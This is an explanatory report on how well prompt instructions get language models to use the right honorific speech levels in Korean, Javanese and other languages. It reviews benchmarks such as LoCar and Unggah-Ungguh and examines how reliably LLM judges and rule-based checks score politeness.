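# Whether prompt instructions alone make language models follow culture-specific social norms in non-English and low-resource languages

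## What a prompt can ask for and what honorific languages require

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, which is called the prompt. Developers who build a tutor or a car's voice assistant on such a model write part of the prompt themselves, usually as plain sentences about the task, the tone and the person the model will address. Some of those sentences concern social norms, which are a culture's shared expectations about how to greet, thank, refuse or apologise.

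A developer prompting in English can write "be polite" and expect a tolerable result, since English speakers show politeness mostly through wording. Korean and Javanese speakers mark the listener's standing in the grammar or vocabulary of almost every sentence. In these languages, "be polite" doesn't specify which of several fixed forms the model should use, and the wrong form can offend even when the content is correct.

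### Ways of steering a model

Prompt-only steering means changing a model's behaviour through written instructions alone, with no worked examples, second pass or training. The instructions may name a form ("answer in the hapsyo style"), describe a situation ("the user is your grandmother") or list a page of rules. Cultural prompting is a type of prompt-only steering that names the country or culture for which the model should answer.

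Few-shot prompting adds exemplars, which are worked examples of the desired output, to the prompt. In exemplar-guided refinement, the model writes a draft and then rewrites it to match an exemplar that an expert has corrected. Hong, Choi and Kim (2025) distinguish the two by how the exemplars are chosen. A few-shot prompt uses the same ones every time, whereas their system *NormGenesis*, which generates dialogues in English, Chinese and Korean, looks up exemplars that resemble the draft in intention, emotional tone and the speakers' roles. Fine-tuning trains the model further, changing its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the effect lasts whatever the prompt contains.

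| Method | What the developer supplies | Passes over the text | Model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only steering | Instructions | One | Unchanged |
| Few-shot prompting | Instructions and a few exemplars | One | Unchanged |
| Exemplar-guided refinement | Instructions and expert-corrected exemplars | Two or more | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning | A set of training texts | One, after training | Changed |

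Exemplars are also part of the prompt, so the common phrase "prompting versus other methods" is misleading. Hong and colleagues contrast their approach with prompt-only methods, yet their revision step is itself a prompt to an unmodified model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The phrase covers two separate comparisons, one between telling a model what to do and showing it, and the other between leaving the weights alone and training them. A result on the first has no direct bearing on the second. Some researchers also include an exemplar only to set the layout of the answer, and such an exemplar may teach the model nothing about the norm.

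### How languages mark rank

An honorific is a word or grammatical form that marks respect, and linguists classify honorifics by who receives the respect. Some show respect for the listener, whatever the sentence is about. For example, a Korean waiter who says the soup is hot can show respect for the guest through the verb ending. Others show respect for the person under discussion, who may be absent. The listener and the person under discussion can also be the same, as with the French *vous*.

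In modern Chinese the choice is largely between two words for "you", *nǐ* among familiars and *nín* where the speaker wants to show respect. The verb stays the same. Educated speakers once used far more honorific and self-lowering words, but most fell out of use in the twentieth century. Some survive in formal speech, such as *lìng dì* for the listener's younger brother and *jiā dì* for one's own.

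Hindi and Bengali each have three pronouns for "you". In rising order of respect, they are *tū*, *tum* and *āp* in Hindi and *tui*, *tumi* and *āpni* in Bengali. The verb agrees with the pronoun in both languages, so "Go!" in Hindi is *jā* with *tū*, *jāo* with *tum* and *jāie* with *āp*. A writer who starts with *āp* and slips into the *tum* form of the verb makes both a grammatical and a social mistake.

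Korean grammarians traditionally count six speech levels, fixed sets of verb endings that a speaker chooses by relationship to the listener. *Building Korean Linguistic Resource for NLU Data Generation* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2022), which describes a generator of training sentences for banking chatbots, lists four formal levels (hapsyo, hao, hage and haera, from most to least respectful) and two informal ones (haeyo, which is polite, and hae, which is not). Hao and hage are fading from use. The levels that matter most for a chatbot are hae, used with children and close friends; haeyo, used with strangers and most seniors; and hapsyo, used in broadcasts, in business meetings and with customers. Every complete sentence ends in one of the six levels, so a model writing Korean cannot stay neutral by default as it can in English.

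Korean marks respect for the person under discussion separately from politeness to the listener. The speaker adds the suffix *-si-* to the verb, changes the subject particle from *-i* or *-ga* to *-kkeseo*, and replaces a few common verbs entirely, as when *meokda*, "to eat", becomes *deusida*. Speakers also lower themselves by using *jeo* instead of *na* for "I", and when addressing superiors they mostly replace "you" with a title ending in *-nim*. One pupil can tell another *seonsaengnimi osyeo*, "the teacher is coming", with *-si-* in the verb to show respect for the teacher and the intimate hae ending for the friend.

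Javanese speakers mark rank mainly by choosing different words. *Tingkat Tutur Pengisi Fungsi Subjek Bahasa Korea dan Bahasa Jawa*, an Indonesian comparison of Korean and Javanese, describes respect for the subject of a sentence as mainly grammatical in Korean and lexical in Javanese. *Linguistic Development in Java* lists four classes of vocabulary: ngoko (ordinary), madya (semi-polite), krama (polite) and krama inggil (high polite), which has a humble counterpart for referring to oneself. Speakers combine these classes into speech levels, and scholars disagree on how many there are. *Impoliteness in Javanese* gives three, while *Linguistic Development in Java* allows for as many as ten.

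Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?*, use a modern scheme of four:

- Ngoko, for equals and people of lower status.
- Ngoko alus, which keeps the ngoko frame but adds respectful words, for someone slightly higher.
- Krama, for people of higher status or people the speaker does not know.
- Krama alus, for people of much higher status and very formal occasions.

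The verb "to eat", for example, is *mangan* in ngoko and *nedha* in krama, but *dhahar* in both ngoko alus and krama alus, because *dhahar* honours the eater whoever is listening. The disagreement over the number of levels also makes "Use krama" a less exact prompt instruction than it seems, because "krama" names a class of words in one description and a level in another.

### Why the Korean verb is hard to adjust

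Korean is an agglutinative language, which means that speakers build a verb by adding suffixes to a stem, each with its own function. For example, *osyeotseumnida* ("came", said of a respected person at the hapsyo level) contains *o-* (come), *-si-* (respect for the subject), *-eot-* (past tense) and *-seumnida* (a statement at the hapsyo level). Neighbouring suffixes can fuse, as *-si-* and *-eot-* do here into *-syeot-*, so replacing one string of letters with another will not reliably change the level.

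The final ending also depends on the type of sentence. At the hapsyo level, a statement ends in *-mnida* or *-seumnida*, a question in *-mnikka* or *-seumnikka*, and a command in *-sipsio*. At the haeyo level, all three share one basic form in *-yo*, and intonation or context distinguishes them.

Linguists call a language with this many forms per word morphologically rich. Yoon and colleagues' grammar for the wording of requests to a bank, which covers question words, auxiliary verbs and endings, contains about 9.5 million patterns, not counting bank or product names. Many of those patterns must be rare in any real collection of text, so a model will often have to compose the right form from its parts because the whole form rarely or never appeared in its training data.

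### One request in two languages

Farhansyah and colleagues record the request "Bring that orange" at all four Javanese levels. The table shows three of these versions beside their Korean equivalents. Within each language, each column reads downwards as a sentence.

| Language | Meaning | To a friend | To a stranger | To a superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | *(level)* | hae | haeyo | hapsyo |
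| | that | geu | geu | geu |
| | orange | orenji | orenji | orenji |
| | bring | gajyeowa | gajyeowa | gajyeowa |
| | do (me) the favour | jwo | juseyo | jusipsio |
| Javanese | *(level)* | ngoko | krama | krama alus |
| | you | (none) | sampeyan | panjenengan |
| | bring | nggawaa | mbekta | ngampil |
| | orange | jeruk | jeram | jeram |
| | that | kuwi | menika | menika |

Only the last word of the Korean sentence changes. Both polite versions also carry the respect suffix *-si-* because the listener will do the bringing. The sentence is an easy case because it mentions nobody. If the speaker adds "to me", *na* has to become *jeo*. If the speaker calls the listener by name, the friendly ending *-a* or *-ya* has to be replaced by a title with *-nim*.

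In the Javanese sentence, all three words change between friend and stranger, and a pronoun is added. Between stranger and superior, the pronoun and verb change again, but "orange" and "that" stay the same because the two kinds of respect are separate. *Jeram* ("orange") and *menika* ("that") honour the listener as listener, and krama already includes them. *Panjenengan* and *ngampil* honour the person who is to act. The remaining level, ngoko alus, also shows this division, since *Panjenengan ngampil jeruk kuwi* combines the respectful pronoun and verb with the everyday words for "that orange".

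Such changes have to agree with one another. A speaker who begins with the krama word for "already", *sampun*, cannot finish the sentence with the ngoko *kuwi*. Longer sentences need more replacements. For *LORAXBENCH*, a collection of test questions in Indonesian and 19 local languages, Aji and Cohn (2025) had professional translators write the same material in ngoko and in krama. In one ten-word sentence about a battle against the Romans, six words differ between the versions, and two of the four that stay the same are proper names. Across the Javanese material, the similarity between the two versions, measured as shared words divided by all distinct words, is 0.11. Part of that gap probably reflects the translators' taste, since two people rarely translate a sentence identically even within one register. Still, a model that tried to turn ngoko into krama by adding a polite word or two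 would miss most of the required changes.

Korean speakers also match levels to listeners less strictly than the table suggests. They use *juseyo* to many superiors, and a conversation between strangers may start in hapsyo and shift to haeyo. A speaker might well avoid giving a superior a command and instead ask *gajyeowa jusigetseumnikka*, "would you bring it?" Politeness also requires more than correct forms. According to *Impoliteness in Javanese*, native speakers also consider breaches of social behaviour rude when no honorific is involved.

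### Knowledge, judgement and production

In one situation that Farhansyah and colleagues wrote for their tests, a grandchild hands a grandmother her glasses. The grandchild should speak krama alus and the grandmother ngoko. If a model writes the grandchild's line in ngoko, the line alone doesn't show which of three causes is responsible, and each needs a different remedy. The model may lack the knowledge that Javanese grandchildren speak to grandparents in krama alus. It may make an error of judgement, being able to state the rule when asked but not applying it here, perhaps because the prompt mentions the relationship only in passing. Or it may be able to select krama alus but not produce the words.

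Choosing the right speech level can be hard even for someone who knows the rules. In another of the same situations, two peers on familiar terms talk about what the father of one of them ate that day. Their equality points to ngoko, but the expected level for both is ngoko alus, evidently because the father deserves respect. In Korean, a child who tells a grandfather that father has not come yet traditionally leaves out the honorifics for the father, since the grandfather outranks him. Some Koreans do the same when talking about managers in an office, although this departs from traditional etiquette. A prompt that lists who outranks whom would not settle either the Javanese or the Korean case without a further rule about the people being talked about.

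Producing the right honorific level is harder in longer answers, because a model may get the first sentence right and lapse in the fourth. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a test of Korean in-car assistants, therefore checks the verb ending of every sentence and fails the whole answer if one ending is at the wrong level. This standard suits a car maker that has specified one level for its product. It would be too strict as a measure of whether a model sounds natural, because Korean speakers move between haeyo and hapsyo in ordinary conversation.

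Researchers can distinguish the three abilities by varying what they ask. A model doesn't have to judge which level fits if the prompt names it, but it needs all three abilities if the prompt gives only the speakers' roles. Asking it to label a finished sentence tests whether it recognises the forms, which is a narrower ability than knowing who should use them with whom. Farhansyah and colleagues set separate tasks of each kind, asking models to label a sentence, rewrite it at a named level, and write an exchange between two people of stated rank.

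The division also suggests where instructions should help. An instruction can state a rule that the model lacks, and it can name the speech level so that the model doesn't have to judge which one fits. But it can't supply the vocabulary of krama unless the prompt contains a dictionary. An exemplar supplies a little of that vocabulary and shows how the words fit together, while fine-tuning on enough text could supply much more. Prompt instructions alone should therefore work best where the model can already produce the forms and only needs to be told which to use. This is only an expectation, since a model can also fail to follow an instruction that it is able to carry out.

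### What "low-resource" means

Whether a model can use honorific forms correctly depends partly on how much text in the language it was trained on. Researchers call a language low-resource when little digital text or annotated data (text that people have labelled, for example by speech level) exists for it, but they use different cutoffs. A widely used classification, which Pratik Joshi and colleagues published in 2020, sorts languages into six classes, 0 to 5, by the amount of labelled and unlabelled data available. Chinese is in class 5, which has the most data, Korean is in class 4, and Javanese is in class 1.

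The number of speakers does not explain the difference. *One Country, 700+ Languages* (Aji, Winata and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of Javanese speakers at 84 million, yet the Javanese Wikipedia held less than 50 megabytes of articles in November 2021, while the Italian Wikipedia held more than 3 gigabytes for a comparable number of speakers. Javanese made up 0.001 per cent of CC-100, a multilingual collection of text for training language models, and 0.6 million of the 6.3 trillion tokens (the word pieces that models process) in mC4, another such collection. These counts are about five years old, and developers of leading models seldom publish the make-up of their training data, so the present share of Javanese is hard to know.

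Hong and colleagues nevertheless call both Korean and Chinese low-resource. The term makes more sense for dialogues labelled for social norms, which are scarce in Korean, than for the languages themselves, where it is hard to defend. Yoon and colleagues report a similar shortage of public Korean data for training task-oriented chatbots, which they attribute to privacy and the cost of human labour. A language can have plenty of news and encyclopaedia articles but few labelled examples of a junior employee apologising to a manager.

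Javanese has both shortages, and they affect its polite registers most. Aji and Cohn note that these registers appear less in online text than casual speech does. To assemble 4,024 sentences with reliable labels, Farhansyah and colleagues had to scan pages of a printed dictionary of speech levels, correct the machine-read text by hand and add sentences from other reference books. Only 590 of the sentences were in ngoko alus and 601 in krama alus. People who could write more are not easy to find either, as Aji and colleagues observe that some Javanese speakers do not understand krama and that the number able to use it is falling.

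The label therefore affects how to interpret a failure. When a model that writes fluent Korean uses the wrong verb ending, a general lack of Korean text is an unlikely cause, and poor judgement, inconsistency or the instruction itself is more likely. When a model uses the wrong level in Javanese, its training data may contain too little krama for it to write that level, in which case a better-worded prompt would change little.

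## Tests that name the speech level in the prompt

Prompt instructions alone should be most likely to work when they name the speech level and the language is well-resourced, as Korean is. The cleanest test of such an instruction is *LoCar*. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, built it with the car maker BMW, and Jeong and colleagues presented it at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

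### Eleven models answer a driver

*LoCar* tests an in-car assistant on questions about the car and on navigation. The team generated the car questions from sections of owner's manuals. The navigation questions range from finding a restaurant to responding to a driver who wants directions to a remote mountain to abandon a dog. For each question, the researchers picked a speech level (hae, haeyo or hapsyo) at random and told the model to answer at that level. They print the judges' prompts in full but describe this instruction only in general terms, so it is hard to know how much its wording helped the model.

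Some questions came several turns into a conversation, and their prompts included the earlier turns, with reference answers in place of the model's own. *LoCar* has every reference answer at all three speech levels. If the answers in the prompt matched the assigned level, they also served as examples of it, so that part of the test did not measure the effect of instructions alone.

Judging from the score tables, each model seems to have given about 600 answers, or roughly 200 per level. With 200 answers, a score near 0.5 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The table gives the share of answers that kept to the assigned level throughout.

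| Model | Developer | hae | haeyo | hapsyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| HCX-DASH-002 | Naver (Korea) | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| EXAONE 4.0.1 32B | LG (Korea) | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
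| HCX-007 | Naver (Korea) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Solar Pro 3 | Upstage (Korea) | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Kanana 1.5 | Kakao (Korea) | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

Jeong and colleagues report averages of 0.87 for hae, 0.55 for haeyo and 0.66 for hapsyo, but the eleven rows in their table average 0.85, 0.47 and 0.65. Their text also mentions six Korean-developed models where the table has five, but one missing model cannot explain the difference, because it would need a haeyo score above 1. Hae scores highest and haeyo lowest in both sets of averages. The low haeyo score is awkward for developers, who probably request that level most because Korean AI assistants usually use it.

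The five models from Korean companies scored lower on average than the six foreign models at all three speech levels, with 0.27 against 0.64 for haeyo. But one of the five, HCX-DASH-002, had the highest hapsyo score of any model, one point above Gemini. Size may explain some of the gap, since Kanana has 15.7 billion parameters and Qwen3 has 235 billion.

An earlier test suggests the same thing. In *KITE*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) gave older models 100 instructions specific to Korean and used rules to check the answers. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o followed 61 per cent of the requirements, and three Korean-developed models followed between 33 and 49 per cent. Only a quarter of the instructions concerned honorifics, such as turning a polite sentence into casual speech. The rest asked for things like acrostic poems and native Korean numerals, and the published score combines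 all of them.

The rows of the *LoCar* table are more informative than the averages. Solar scored 0.79 for hapsyo but 0.20 for haeyo, and Llama and EXAONE have a similar imbalance. Claude Haiku scores higher on haeyo. Jeong and colleagues observe that models often confuse the two polite levels. The lopsided scores suggest that many models default to one of these levels and that the instruction only partly overrides this default.

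*LoCar* has no condition without an instruction, so it cannot show what those habits are, but a study of another model gives some idea of their strength. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) gave 637 Korean prompts to Qwen3.8-27B with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer normally supplies). Among the answers whose endings Han's program could classify, 93.9 per cent were in a formal register. A model with that habit would do well on a hapsyo test even if the instruction had no effect.

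The hae scores are therefore the better evidence that instructions work, because an assistant would be unlikely to address a driver in intimate speech unless told to. Five of the eleven models did so in at least 96 per cent of the answers that called for it. These models could follow a named speech level when it differed sharply from their usual one, but they had more trouble distinguishing the two polite levels.

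### What one wrong sentence costs

An answer fails *LoCar* if even one sentence is at the wrong speech level, so scores drop quickly as answers get longer. If a model gets the ending right in 95 per cent of its sentences, and each sentence succeeds or fails independently, a five-sentence answer passes about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵) and an eight-sentence answer about 66 per cent (0.95⁸).

| Sentences with the right ending | 3-sentence answers that pass | 5-sentence answers that pass | 8-sentence answers that pass |
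|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 92% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 66% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 43% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 17% |

The same calculation can be reversed to estimate the share of sentences that were right. If answers had five sentences, GPT-5.1's score of 0.71 for hapsyo would correspond to about 93 per cent of sentences being right, and Kanana's 0.07 for haeyo to about 59 per cent. Kanana could therefore have written most of its sentences in haeyo and still failed 93 answers out of 100.

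Independence is a generous assumption, though. A model's first sentence becomes part of the text it continues, so a model that opens in hapsyo will tend to stay there. In the extreme case, where every answer keeps to one level throughout, Kanana's 0.07 means that it disregarded the instruction 93 per cent of the time. The truth is probably between these two cases. A count of correct sentences would settle the question, but *LoCar*'s results do not include one.

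If a model uses the wrong speech level in one sentence out of ten, a developer can have a program find that sentence and request a new one. This is less practical when the model uses the wrong level throughout, because the program would have to request nearly every sentence again, with little reason to expect the second attempt to be better.

Answer length may also distort the comparison between models. Judges rated each answer's conciseness from 1 to 3, and the five models that averaged below 2.6 all scored 0.52 or less for haeyo. Kanana was the wordiest of the eleven models. Longer answers create more chances for a wrong ending, so some of these models may control endings better per sentence than their scores suggest. But wordiness cannot explain why Solar did so much better in hapsyo than in haeyo, unless its haeyo answers were far longer.

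### Why language models make poor judges of speech level

Researchers who test thousands of answers usually rely on LLM judges, which are language models that score other models' output, instead of having people read every answer. Jeong and colleagues first checked whether such judges could recognise Korean speech levels. Three people labelled each answer in a reference set, and the majority label counted as correct. Eight candidate judges then labelled the same answers.

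On average, the judges agreed with people 69 per cent of the time. They did worst on hapsyo, at 56 per cent. People had accepted 21 of the 54 hapsyo answers in the reference set, or 39 per cent. Three judges (Claude 3 Haiku, HCX-DASH-002 and Kanana) did not discriminate at all, agreeing with people on 39 per cent of these answers, the score a judge would get by accepting every one. GPT-5-mini, a newer model, reached only 48 per cent.

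To fix this, the team checked the verb endings mechanically. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, splits the answer into sentences, and a rule compares the end of each sentence with short lists of endings. The answer fails if any sentence has an ending that belongs to another speech level and not to the assigned one. Answers that pass go on to LLM judges.

| Speech level | Agreement with people, LLM judge alone | Agreement with people, endings check added |
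|---|---|---|
| hae | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| haeyo | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| hapsyo | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.94 |

For hapsyo, the rule seems to account for nearly all of the judges' agreement with the human labels. The scores of the three judges that had apparently accepted every answer rose from 0.39 to 1.00 once the rule was added. Since these judges rejected nothing themselves, the rule alone must have reproduced the human labels on all 54 answers.

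These figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the team added the check after watching judges fail during calibration and appears to have measured the improvement on the same reference set. The human labels for hapsyo are also open to dispute, since the annotators split on 14 of the 54 answers. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters from 0 (chance level) to 1 (complete agreement), was only 0.65 for hapsyo, compared with 0.95 for hae. Some annotators may have accepted a single haeyo sentence in an otherwise formal reply, as many Koreans would.

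For the main test, the researchers kept three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1) and took a majority vote. Two of the judges were also among the eleven models tested, so they voted on their own answers. DeepSeek's score of 0.43 for haeyo suggests that this gave little advantage.

The same problem can arise in studies that don't involve cars. When an LLM judge alone scores Korean politeness, the results may reflect what the judge misses as much as how well the model performs. Readers should discount the finer distinctions in such a study unless people or a grammatical check have confirmed them.

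### What the endings check can get wrong

The check looks only for very short endings. It accepts *-yo* for haeyo, *-o*, *-da* and *-kka* for hapsyo, and *-eo*, *-hae*, *-ya*, *-da* and *-kka* for hae. The overlap between hapsyo and hae is partly justified, because *-kka* ends both the formal question *gamnikka* ("are you going?") and the intimate suggestion *galkka* ("shall we go?"). But a model told to use hae can answer entirely in formal statements ending in *-mnida* and still pass. The plain written style, as in *handa* ("does"), also passes as hapsyo.

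Detecting such answers depends on the LLM judges. In the reference set, the judging method passed 13 per cent of the hae answers that people had rejected. A model that ignored the hae instruction altogether might therefore have scored around 0.13. The best five models scored between 0.96 and 1.00, so the overlap cannot have produced their results.

The rule can also mark a correct answer wrong. Korean assistants often reply in lists, and a heading or clipped note has no verb ending to check. The Korean words for "radio" and "audio" both end in the syllable *o*, as formal commands do. If the splitter treated a heading ending in either word as a sentence, the rule would classify it as hapsyo and fail an otherwise correct haeyo answer. A note such as *jeomgeom piryo* ("inspection needed") ends in *yo* and would make a hapsyo answer fail in the same way, and *aniyo*, an ordinary polite "no",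 might too. The rule would also miss some lapses, because its hae list omits common endings such as *-a*, *-ji* and *-ne*.

It is hard to say how often this happened in the main test. Even with no errors in 54 hapsyo answers, the true error rate could be about 5 per cent. For haeyo, the final method disagreed with people on 7 per cent of answers. Errors on that scale could reorder models with similar scores, but they could not produce a gap as wide as the one between haeyo and hae.

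Other checks of this type have had similar problems. After Han trained Qwen3.8-27B to write more briefly and with less formatting, the program could classify the endings of only 448 out of 637 answers, down from 627 before training. In Japanese, spelling also causes problems. *Omoshiroi* ("interesting") can be written with Chinese characters or entirely in the phonetic script, and *Controlling Translation Formality Using Pre-trained Multilingual Language Models* (2022) reports that a scorer that matched exact strings counted such variants as formality errors.

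### Formality instructions in translation

*LoCar* covers one language and one setting, and it uses only text, whereas a real car would add speech recognition and synthesis. Newer models have since replaced most of the eleven it tested, but nobody outside the project can rerun it on them because an industry partner owns part of the data. KT, a Korean telecoms company, also tests its models on Korean usage with in-house benchmarks, according to *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), so its results are just as hard for outsiders to check.

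Most of the other evidence comes from translation, and some of it is far more favourable. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, translate English into eight languages, including Hindi and Japanese, with a one-line instruction to use the formal or the informal register. The model used the requested register in 95.0 per cent of scorable cases. They tested each sentence with both instructions, so a model that always used the same register would have got 50 per cent. Testing both was important because the model's default register varied widely. When the prompt named no register, the model used formal Hindi in 95 per cent of scorable call-centre sentences and formal Italian in about 1 per cent of those from casual chats.

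The result conflicts with *LoCar*'s less than it seems to. Merx and colleagues scored short segments one at a time. A model that gets 95 per cent of single sentences right would get all five sentences right in only about 77 per cent of five-sentence answers, which is close to what the better models achieved in Korean. The task was also easier because the model only had to tell formal from informal, not one polite level from another. The study's main experiments also put three worked examples in every prompt. If the formality test did too, its figure reflects the effect of the examples as well as the instruction.

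Accuracy fell to 71.1 per cent in Hindi, 78.9 in French and 79.4 in Japanese when the prompt described the audience and subject as well as naming the register, though it stayed above 90 in the other five languages. Perhaps the added details sometimes suggested a different register from the one named. The Japanese figure needs particular caution because the scoring method drops any translation without a recognised formality marker. In a related condition of the same experiment, only 39 per cent of Japanese translations had one.

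The evidence for newer models is thinner. *IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on translation instructions in seven languages, including Korean and Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92 per cent on prompts with a single requirement and 85 per cent on prompts with several. But register was only one type of requirement, alongside glossaries and file formats, and an LLM judge scored it with no check of verb endings. Given what *LoCar* found about such judges, a high score is weak evidence that a model can keep haeyo apart from hapsyo.

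Practitioners still take precautions. In *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), a study of how to detect machine-written Korean, researchers had several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Solar Pro 3, revise newspaper editorials and paper abstracts. These genres use the plain *-da* style, and the researchers told the models in every prompt to keep it in each sentence and never switch to *-seumnida* or *-yo*. The AI company Cohere went further and trained its translation model on examples labelled by formality in eight languages, including Korean and Japanese, after human raters found that an early version had trouble keeping to the expected formality (*North Small Translate*, 2026).

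Merx and colleagues also tested Javanese, which has much less text available than these languages, in another part of their study. The instructions there described tone and audience rather than a speech level. For Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, adding them did more harm than good, raising the share of Javanese translations that failed outright from 7.0 to 45.5 per cent. The failed outputs were typically in another language, such as Indonesian, or were not translations at all. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions almost never failed in this way. A developer who picks a small model to save money may therefore find that asking for the right tone makes the model more likely to produce the wrong language.

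## Tests in which the model must infer the right form from the relationship

Jeong and colleagues specified the speech level in their tests of Korean car assistants, but many real prompts leave that choice to the model. For example, a developer may write that the users are retired patients, or a user may ask for a message to a former teacher, and the model has to infer the right form from the relationship. A wrong form alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the necessary knowledge, misjudged the relationship or failed to produce the right form, so these tests are most informative when the same researchers also measured each ability separately.

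### Javanese conversations between people of stated rank

Farhansyah and colleagues tested whether models can infer the right Javanese speech level from the speakers' relationship, using their dataset *Unggah-Ungguh*, named after the Javanese system of speech etiquette. For the conversation test, they wrote 160 scenarios, each with two roles and a context, such as an older sibling asking a younger one what they learned at school. The context states who has the higher status, and the model writes one line for each speaker. The prompt is in English, doesn't mention speech levels, and includes one sample conversation to show the layout.

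The seven models are from the 2024 generation. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are large commercial models, and the other five are open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Three of the open models have a regional focus. Sailor2 covers South-East Asian languages, and the two SahabatAI models are versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 adapted for Indonesia. The team scored the results by fine-tuning a small Javanese model, DistilBERT, to recognise speech levels and comparing its label for each line with the level they had assigned to that speaker.

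A second version of the prompt included a short guide to when Javanese speakers use each of the four levels. The table gives the percentage of lines at the expected level. The last row shows what a program would score if it wrote every line in ngoko, the everyday level.

| Model | First speaker | First speaker, with guide | Second speaker | Second speaker, with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.5 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
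| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.3 | 42.5 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
| Sailor2 8B | 48.8 | 45.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5 | 41.3 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 | 42.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| SahabatAI (Llama 3) | 41.9 | 41.3 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| SahabatAI (Gemma 2) | 41.3 | 43.1 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| *Always ngoko* | 43.1 | 43.1 | 60.6 | 60.6 |

No model clearly did better than the baseline program. The scenarios call for ngoko in 69 of the 160 first lines and 97 of the second lines, and almost every score is within a few points of those shares. Sailor2's best result is nine lines above the baseline, which is within the margin of error for 160 scenarios. The second speaker's scores look better because more of those lines should be in ngoko. At the other three levels, the models did better with the first speaker.

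The models did write some polite Javanese. In one scenario, a grandfather gives his grandchild pocket money, and Gemini has the child reply *Inggih, Mbah. Kula badhe sregep sinau* ("Yes, Grandfather. I will study hard"), with krama words for "yes", "I" and "will". Errors elsewhere must have offset such successes. The scoring may also be too lenient in places, because many outputs contained Indonesian words or broken grammar, and a classifier with only four labels has to assign a Javanese level even to a garbled line.

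The guide made almost no difference. Across the seven models, average accuracy fell from 43.5 to 42.6 per cent for the first speaker and rose from 58.2 to 58.8 per cent for the second. The guide should have helped if the models had lacked only the rules, so this result suggests a problem with judgement or production. But the guide's rules were not very good. They recommend krama among equals who are not close and krama alus among equals who don't know each other, so two strangers of the same rank fit both descriptions. The guide also contains no Javanese vocabulary.

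The expected answers are stricter than the custom they represent. The paper's explanation of the task has a student speak krama alus to a teacher, but one of its sample scenarios with the same two roles expects krama, so a model that followed the explanation would fail it. Because the test used only two English prompts and accepted one level per line, it shows that these models did badly with little help, but it can't show that no instruction would have worked.

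The cause of an error can be hard to identify. In the scenario about what a friend's father ate, which calls for ngoko alus and the verb *dhahar*, the SahabatAI model based on Llama 3 wrote *Apa sing dimakan bapakmu dina iki?* ("What did your father eat today?"), using the Indonesian word *dimakan*. The model may have failed to account for the respect due to the father, or it may have lacked the Javanese word.

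### How well the models recognise each level

The rest of the dataset helps separate these explanations. It has 1,419 sentences in ngoko, 1,414 in krama, and smaller sets in ngoko alus and krama alus. Versions of the same sentence that differ only in level are grouped together. After the first round of corrections, a second native speaker checked every sentence and fixed another 58 errors.

In the classification task, the model had to label a sentence with one of the four levels, which the prompt named but didn't define. GPT-4o did best of the prompted models, with 53.5 per cent correct. A simple program that looks up each word in a dictionary and applies a few rules got 88.4 per cent, and the fine-tuned DistilBERT got 95.7 per cent on sentences held back from its training. The training set included other versions of some of those sentences. When the team kept all versions of a sentence together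 in either the training set or the test set, DistilBERT still got 93.1 per cent, so the words alone are nearly enough to identify the level.

Farhansyah and colleagues conclude that the large models lean towards ngoko, but their figures show a more varied pattern. They published each model's precision (the share of sentences given a label that were actually at that level) and recall (the share of sentences at a level that the model labelled correctly), from which readers can calculate how often each model used each label.

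| | Correct (%) | Labelled ngoko (%) | Labelled ngoko alus (%) | Labelled krama (%) | Labelled krama alus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Right answers* | | 35 | 15 | 35 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 53.5 | 41 | 0 | 17 | 41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.7 | 31 | 24 | 5 | 39 |
| SahabatAI (Llama 3) | 48.5 | 41 | 3 | 56 | 1 |
| SahabatAI (Gemma 2) | 47.5 | 59 | 0 | 39 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 66 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
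| Sailor2 8B | 33.6 | 88 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.4 | 0 | 27 | 69 | 3 |

Sailor2 and Llama 3.1 lean heavily towards ngoko, but Gemma 2 almost never used that label. Gemini used it slightly less often than it should have, so its high scores for ngoko reflect how easy the level is to recognise rather than a preference for it. GPT-4o and Gemini both overused krama alus. GPT-4o gave that label to about 1,650 sentences when only 601 should have had it.

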